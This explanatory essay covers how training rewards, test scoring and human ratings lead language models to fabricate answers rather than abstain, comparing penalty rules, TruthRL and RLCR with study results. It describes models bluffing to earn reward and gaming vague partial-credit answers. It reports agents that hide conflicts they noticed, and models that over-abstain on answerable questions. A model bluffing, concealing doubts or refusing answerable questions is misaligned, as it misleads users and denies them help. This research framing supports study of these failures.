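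The nine-to-one ratio is arbitrary, because researchers do not seem to have measured the penalties for abstaining and for being caught on the same scale. Changing either penalty changes when guessing is worthwhile. If the penalty for an exposed fabrication were only three units, bluffing would be worthwhile whenever users noticed fewer than half of all errors. If abstaining had no penalty, as the overall ratings collected by Nahar and colleagues might suggest, guessing would be worthwhile only while users exposed fewer than 10 errors per 100 guesses. If users noticed half of all errors, the accuracy a guess needs would then rise from 60% to 80%.

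An average rate of noticing can also hide large differences between users. Suppose half of an assistant's users notice every second error, the other half notice none, and 30% of its guesses are right. With the original numbers, 100 guesses lose 250 units of trust among the first group and gain 100 among the second. The average is a loss of 75, which is smaller than the 100 lost by abstaining, but only because the second group doesn't notice the assistant's errors.

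### Delayed discovery

The rule ignores when users notice an error, which may be weeks after the reply. Suppose users eventually discover half of all errors, but only half of those during the session. A developer who measures trust at the end of the session would set *d* at 0.25 and conclude that a guess needs only a 20% chance of being right. Over the longer period, *d* is 0.5 and the guess needs a 60% chance.

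Users may also lose more trust when they discover a fabrication late, because they have had time to act on the answer. For example, a student who learns from an examiner that a citation was invented can no longer delete it from the essay, as they could have while still talking to the assistant.

However, users may never connect a bad outcome with the answer that caused it. Jones and colleagues point out that financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to show results, and that many other things affect a job application or a business decision. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer. In such cases, *d* may stay close to zero no matter how long the developer waits.

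Users still accept some of an assistant's answers even after prompt feedback exposes earlier errors. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 61% of participants on a fifth question, after they had learned that its first four answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen that question because participants were unsure of their answer.

### Publicity

One user's discovery can affect many others' trust, as when Google's Bard made its error about the telescope in public. The break-even rule counts only the trust of the person who asked. Suppose that one false answer in a million becomes news, and that each of two million readers then trusts the assistant one unit less. Every false answer would then carry an additional expected loss of two units of trust, whether or not the person who asked notices the error. If users notice 20% of errors, the chance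 of being right needed to justify a guess would rise from 0% to 50%.

Li and Aral's experiment offers some evidence that other people's opinions affect trust. Some participants saw a note under each answer giving the share of users who had found AI answers on that subject helpful. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the share was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. The figures were random, so participants were reacting to ratings unrelated to the answers' quality. News of a specific fabrication would give people a better reason for doubt, though some might conclude that all assistants fabricate and trust the company's competitors less too.

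Publicity also means that bluffing can cause large, sudden losses of trust. A developer might gain trust from a model's guesses for months, then lose more than that in a day when one wrong answer makes the news. Even if each error has only a one-in-a-million chance of becoming news, a model with a billion users gives so many answers that at least one error is almost certain to do so eventually.

### High stakes

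How much trust an assistant loses by abstaining or by being caught in an error depends on the question. A wrong answer about a medicine can injure someone, so being caught might lose the assistant 99 units of trust instead of nine. Even if users noticed only 20% of errors, a guess would then need a 90% chance of being right to be worth making. Abstaining may also lose less trust in such cases, because a user who knows the danger has more reason to accept an admission of ignorance.

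Users are likely to check more carefully when they have more to lose, which would raise the required accuracy further. But the small payments in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, who did not test large sums or threats to participants' reputation, had only modest effects. It would be risky for a developer to assume that users will catch an error just because it is dangerous.

### Users who never notice

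The rule counts an unnoticed fabrication as a success. Its most serious omission is that the user now holds a false belief and may act on it.

A second calculation can show whether a guess is good for the user. Suppose that a right answer is worth one unit to the user, and that believing a wrong one costs four. An abstention is worth nothing, and so is an error that the user notices, if checking takes no effort. A guess then helps the user on average when:

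p > 4(1 − d) ÷ [1 + 4(1 − d)]

| Chance that the user notices an error | Accuracy needed to earn more trust than abstaining | Accuracy needed to benefit the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 76% |

When users notice every error, a guess can harm the assistant's reputation but not the user. As users notice fewer errors, guessing becomes less risky for the assistant's reputation and more risky for the user. If users notice only a fifth of errors, a guess with a 50% chance of being right earns the assistant more trust than abstaining would, but leaves the user worse off on average.

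## What the evidence implies for training rewards

Whether an assistant guesses or abstains depends largely on its training. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes the kinds of answer that get high rewards more likely. If guesses get higher rewards than abstentions, the model learns to guess. Test results and ratings from people are two common kinds of score that can have this effect.

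### Tests that treat an abstention as an error

Kalai and colleagues trace fabrications to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text, and it would learn to fabricate even if every sentence in that text were true. Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting if it labels a statement true whenever it gives that statement a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly also writes falsehoods:

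share of false statements written ≳ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

The sorting task contains equal numbers of true and random false statements. A model that knows nothing about birthdays would sort half of them wrongly, so it would write a false birthday almost every time. The exact formula subtracts two terms, which are small if the model is well calibrated and the question has many possible wrong answers. The estimate is simpler for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

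Later training could still prevent these fabrications. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never fabricate. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrications survive because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" scores zero, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, raises the expected score.

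"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies from 1 to 10. The graders are told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as fabrications, so "I don't know" may score below a flawed answer. Developers use test scores to choose data, model designs and training methods, so a test can encourage guessing even if no model trains on its questions.

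In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran it once without mentioning the scoring and once with an instruction to make a best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
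| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and had slightly higher accuracy than o4-mini. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its abstention rate fell by 61.7 points, so only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. GPT-5-mini had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

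The comparison also shows that developers can resist the incentive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on tests like this one. The evidence that leaderboards cause fabrication is indirect, but it is stronger for rewards because researchers have trained the same model with different rewards and compared the results.

### Ratings that favour an answer over none

The other common signal comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer, then train the assistant to score well with that model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people making these comparisons often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn the same preference.

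Ratings can encourage guessing more strongly than tests do. A test gives errors and abstentions the same score, but participants in a study by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions. If a developer used their ratings as the reward, guessing would earn a higher reward than abstaining, even when every guess was wrong.

Human feedback does not always increase falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. People can mark down a claim they recognise as false, but few would spot an invented birthday. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that human-feedback training made little difference either way. They trained two small models, with and without access to retrieved documents, and tested them on four sets of factual questions. The average share of false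 answers changed by between −4.5 and +4.7 percentage points, from starting levels between 46% and 61%.

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Klein co-founded an AI company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point holds for any reward that depends on how an answer looks to someone who cannot check it.

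### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors more than abstentions. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the developer wants the model to have before it answers. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

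Abstaining scores zero, so answering has a higher expected score only when the model's chance of being right, *p*, is above the threshold, *t*.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. An answer with exactly a 75% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as an abstention. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) The table shows expected scores at four thresholds:

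| Threshold (*t*) | Penalty for an error | Answer with a 50% chance | Answer with an 80% chance | Answer with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy scoring, which makes every guess worthwhile. A developer can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving *t* points for an abstention and none for an error.

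The penalty should depend on how much harm a false answer does. If believing a wrong answer harms the user four times as much as a right one helps, the penalty should be 4, which means the model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. But the same model answers questions about pub quizzes and about medicines, so no single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the penalty in the question, as some school exams have done. An unsure model could then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high.

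Real users rarely say how confident an assistant should be before it answers. An assistant that abstains only when a question mentions a penalty for wrong answers would do well on tests that state the penalty and still fabricate in ordinary conversation. Developers would also need to test models on questions where the model has to work out the stakes itself.

### What the trainer's answer key adds

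A user who asks for someone's birthday usually doesn't know it, but a trainer can choose questions with known answers and check every reply. This raises the chance of noticing an error, as used in the break-even rule, to 1. The trainer can therefore penalize the model heavily for a fabrication, even if hardly any user would have caught it.

The trainer can also ask the same question repeatedly to learn when abstaining is appropriate, which a user who sees a single answer cannot do. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and counted a question as beyond the model's knowledge if none of the answers was right.

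An answer key works only for questions whose answers someone can check, so it doesn't cover a biography of a little-known person or advice about a career. Automatic marking also makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges sometimes accept wrong answers when those answers are long, which would reward a long fabrication. And the model has to apply what it learned from marked questions to the questions users ask.

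Penalties can also change which model looks best. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check for fabrications. The model answered twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below follow from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point:

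| Model | Check | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 61% | 9% | 30% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | No | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 42% | 14% | 44% | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | No | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 36% | 15% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 |
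| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 34% | 20% | 46% | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point per error, it raised every model's score. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions.

These rates are for obscure facts, so they probably overstate how often the models fabricate in everyday use. The researchers also used each model's default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four companies. It does show that models differ greatly in what they do when they lack an answer. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about half of the questions it did not get right, and Gemini 3 Pro on almost none.

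All four were still overconfident. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, each scored below zero without the check, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

### Rewarding abstention: TruthRL

TruthRL gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%. The training method compares several replies to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the model abstained once and fabricated once, and both replies got −1, neither would be above average and the model would learn nothing. Because TruthRL gives the abstention 0, the model learns to prefer it to the fabrication. But when one of the compared replies is right, it earns more than an abstention, so the model learns to answer.

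Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. Two versions differed only in whether abstentions counted as errors:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstentions count as errors | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstentions get 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

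When training counted abstentions as errors, the model almost stopped abstaining. Training with TruthRL halved the wrong answers but also led to about four fewer right answers per 100 questions. On hard questions that almost no version of the model could answer, the TruthRL version abstained 84.5% of the time and gave wrong answers the other 15.5%, while some versions trained for accuracy gave wrong answers nearly every time.

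The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. Wei and colleagues kept +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and tried three values for abstentions. With a reward of *r* for abstaining, answering pays when *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
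| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that a reward of zero strikes the best balance, but this depends on its measure, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If each wrong answer instead subtracts three points, the version with the +0.5 reward is best, scoring 50.5 − 3 × 15.8 ≈ 3 points per 100 questions, compared with −2 for the zero reward. However, raising the reward from zero to +0.5 lost six right answers per 100 questions while removing only 3.6 wrong ones. Raising it from −0.5 to zero had removed 7.5 wrong answers and lost one right answer.

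### Rewarding honest confidence: RLCR

Another approach lets the model answer every question but makes it state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses this reward, where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. That maximum is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

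Some penalties for misplaced confidence make a model better off giving answers it expects to be false. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero.

Damani and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without the confidence term on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

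| Training | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests the error was much larger, though still about half that of the untrained model. Training with the ordinary reward worsened calibration on those tests.

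RLCR does not by itself teach a model to abstain. The expected reward for an honest answer is *p*², where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. This is never below zero, so guessing a birthday with a stated confidence of 1 in 365 would still earn slightly more than abstaining. A developer who wants abstentions has to add a rule, such as withholding any answer with a confidence below 75%.

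### Thresholds that adapt to the question or the user

Several methods from 2026 vary the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers considerably without badly harming performance, especially in larger models. *CalibraRL* (2026) sets the reward separately for each question. The model tries the question several times, and the reward for abstaining depends on how likely its accuracy on that question is to be below a chosen level. Abstaining should then earn a higher reward than answering on questions the model usually gets wrong, but not on those it usually gets right.

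The most direct test of Kalai and colleagues' proposal comes from ByteDance. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed because their model behaved the same way at every threshold.

He et al. blame a step in the training method that divides rewards by their spread. Suppose a model abstains in half of its attempts at a question and answers wrongly in the other half. At a threshold of 50% the rewards are 0 and −1, and at 90% they are 0 and −9. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so the higher penalty has no effect. Most groups of attempts contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model rarely received any signal about the size of the penalty.

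Leaving out the division restores the signal, but a few very large penalties can then dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. He et al. solve this by gradually shrinking all the rewards at high thresholds as training goes on. This doesn't affect whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected reward, because it multiplies the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by the same positive number.

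Across eight tests, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased their 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. The model was still overconfident at the 90% threshold, where at least 90% of its answers should have been right. A user who asks for 90% certainty and gets 81% accuracy may rely on the answers too much.

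### Abstaining too often or on the wrong questions

A model can avoid fabricating by answering very few questions. Nahar and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B wrongly declined to answer 56.77% of the answerable questions in one task of the HalluLens benchmark. A measure that counted only errors among the answers given would have ranked it first.

Over-abstention can also appear in subjects that the training never covered. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, an older method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in every trial attempt. After training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school-level arithmetic problems in GSM8K and got 2.4% right, down from 83% before the training. With TruthRL, it got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%, probably because TruthRL also rewards right answers and so discourages abstaining when the model could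 have answered.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and answer questions that nobody could answer. Nahar and colleagues also describe AbstentionBench, which uses unanswerable questions, and report that even leading models struggled to abstain appropriately. A model may therefore decline an easy question and invent an answer to an impossible one. The overall abstention rate conceals these two mistakes because they can cancel out.

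Extra abstentions are worthwhile only if enough of the withheld answers would have been wrong. At a threshold of 75%, withholding a group of answers improves the score only if more than a quarter of them are wrong. About two-thirds of the answers that the consistency check withheld for Gemini 3 Pro were wrong, well above that minimum. R-Tuning fell below it on the arithmetic problems, where most of the withheld answers would have been right.

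The problem with agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, is often that they don't report doubts that have already come up. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which sources contradicted each other or the model's own beliefs. Some of the more accurate agents recognised the conflict while working but then gave a wrong final answer that didn't mention it. A reward based only on the outcome gives no extra credit for mentioning such a conflict. Telling agents to be more open often made them admit more uncertainty, but also lowered their accuracy.

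### Confidence that does not track correctness

Any method that relies on a model's stated confidence needs that confidence to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration alone does not ensure this. A model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 62% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide when to abstain. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR did better. Given one right and one wrong answer on its training task, it would give the right one higher confidence 69% of the time, where chance is 50%, but it would still often express more confidence in the wrong one.

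A model's stated confidence may also reflect its willingness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence. The models then had to decide whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Their ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

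In four models that answered without lengthy reasoning, verbal ratings of confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 53% to 65% of the time. The models' internal probabilities for their answers did so 62% to 80% of the time. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points.

These models were not trained with RLCR, so the result doesn't show that such training fails. It suggests that a developer should reward a model when its stated confidence matches whether its answers are correct, rather than when it matches the model's later behaviour, because a model can state 95% confidence in a wrong answer and then stand by it.

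### What developers say they want

According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks giving a right answer first, giving no answer second and giving a wrong answer last. A developer who trains on ratings that rank giving no answer last is working against this policy.

The policy doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than admitting ignorance. Penalties of 0.01 and 99 both fit its ranking, but the first makes guessing worthwhile at a 1% chance of being right and the second only at 99%. The "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 does set a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this scoring better than plain accuracy but not suitable for every situation.

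### The objection that users want answers

Developers have a commercial reason not to penalise errors heavily, since people come to an assistant for answers. A model that abstains on half of obscure questions may lose users to a competitor that always replies, even if many of those replies are false. Users are also sometimes right to prefer an answer. A person who wants ideas for a quiz, or who can check a date in seconds, may find a guess more useful than an abstention.

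But a rating given before the user learns whether the answer was correct reflects only how the answer looked, so it is poor evidence of what the user wants. The earlier ratings also suggest that people can dislike individual abstentions and still approve of abstaining as a policy.

The two signals can conflict within a single training run. Suppose a developer penalises errors by *L* points but also adds a bonus of *s* points for giving any answer, because people rate answers above abstentions. Answering then pays when:

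p > (L − s)/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and no bonus for answering, a model scores better by answering than by abstaining only when its confidence is above 75%. A one-point bonus lowers this threshold to 50%, and a three-point bonus removes it. To restore the 75% threshold with a one-point bonus, the developer would have to raise the penalty to 7. A penalty that looks strict may therefore have little effect if the reward model favours answers.

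People can tell whether a reply is clear, polite and relevant, and whether an abstention gives a reason or suggests where else to look, but they usually cannot tell whether an unfamiliar date is right. One solution is to use an answer key, where one exists, to determine whether the model is rewarded for answering or abstaining, and to use ratings only to compare two right answers or two abstentions. The ratings would then improve the wording of "I don't know" without teaching the model to avoid saying it.

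The case for rewarding abstention is therefore strongest for questions with checkable answers, serious consequences and users who cannot easily spot an error. It is weakest where mistakes do little harm or the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. When confidence is a poor guide, a large penalty for wrong answers mainly makes the model abstain too often, and developers may gain more by giving it a search tool. But accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

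### Hedged and partial answers

An assistant that is unsure can also hedge or answer less specifically. Kalai and colleagues note that language models tend to bluff with an exact date, such as "September 30", when "sometime in autumn" would be safer. They suggest a model should give the most useful answer for which its confidence exceeds a set threshold. For example, a model that is 5% sure of the date but 95% sure of the season would give the season.

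Most tests would mark "autumn" wrong because they accept only the date. To reward it, the trainer has to give partial credit. Suppose a right date earns one point, a right season 0.4, and any error costs three. The expected scores are:

| Reply | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact date | 5% | 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 |
| The season | 95% | 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.23 |

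The partial answer is better than both alternatives, but it has to be very reliable because it gets a smaller reward than a full answer when right and the same penalty when wrong. In this example, naming the season is worthwhile only if the model is more than 88% sure of it.

Partial answers may also help to keep users' trust, as the experiment with AI-written biographies suggests.

Developers could use the existing RLCR reward to train models to hedge. It penalises doubt about right answers as well as confidence in wrong ones, so a model cannot do well by hedging everything. But the reward depends on the number the model states, not on what a user does with it. In the medical experiments described earlier, verbal hedges helped users reject some false answers, while numerical scores did not reliably improve their accuracy. A number can also sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example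 of an assistant that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Developers would need to turn confidence into wording that people understand, then test whether that wording changes users' decisions.

Both options give a model new ways to earn reward without being useful. For example, the answer "He was born in one of the twelve months" is certain to be right, so partial answers have to get less credit as they become vaguer. Someone has to decide how much credit to give for each kind of question, which is harder than marking a date right or wrong.
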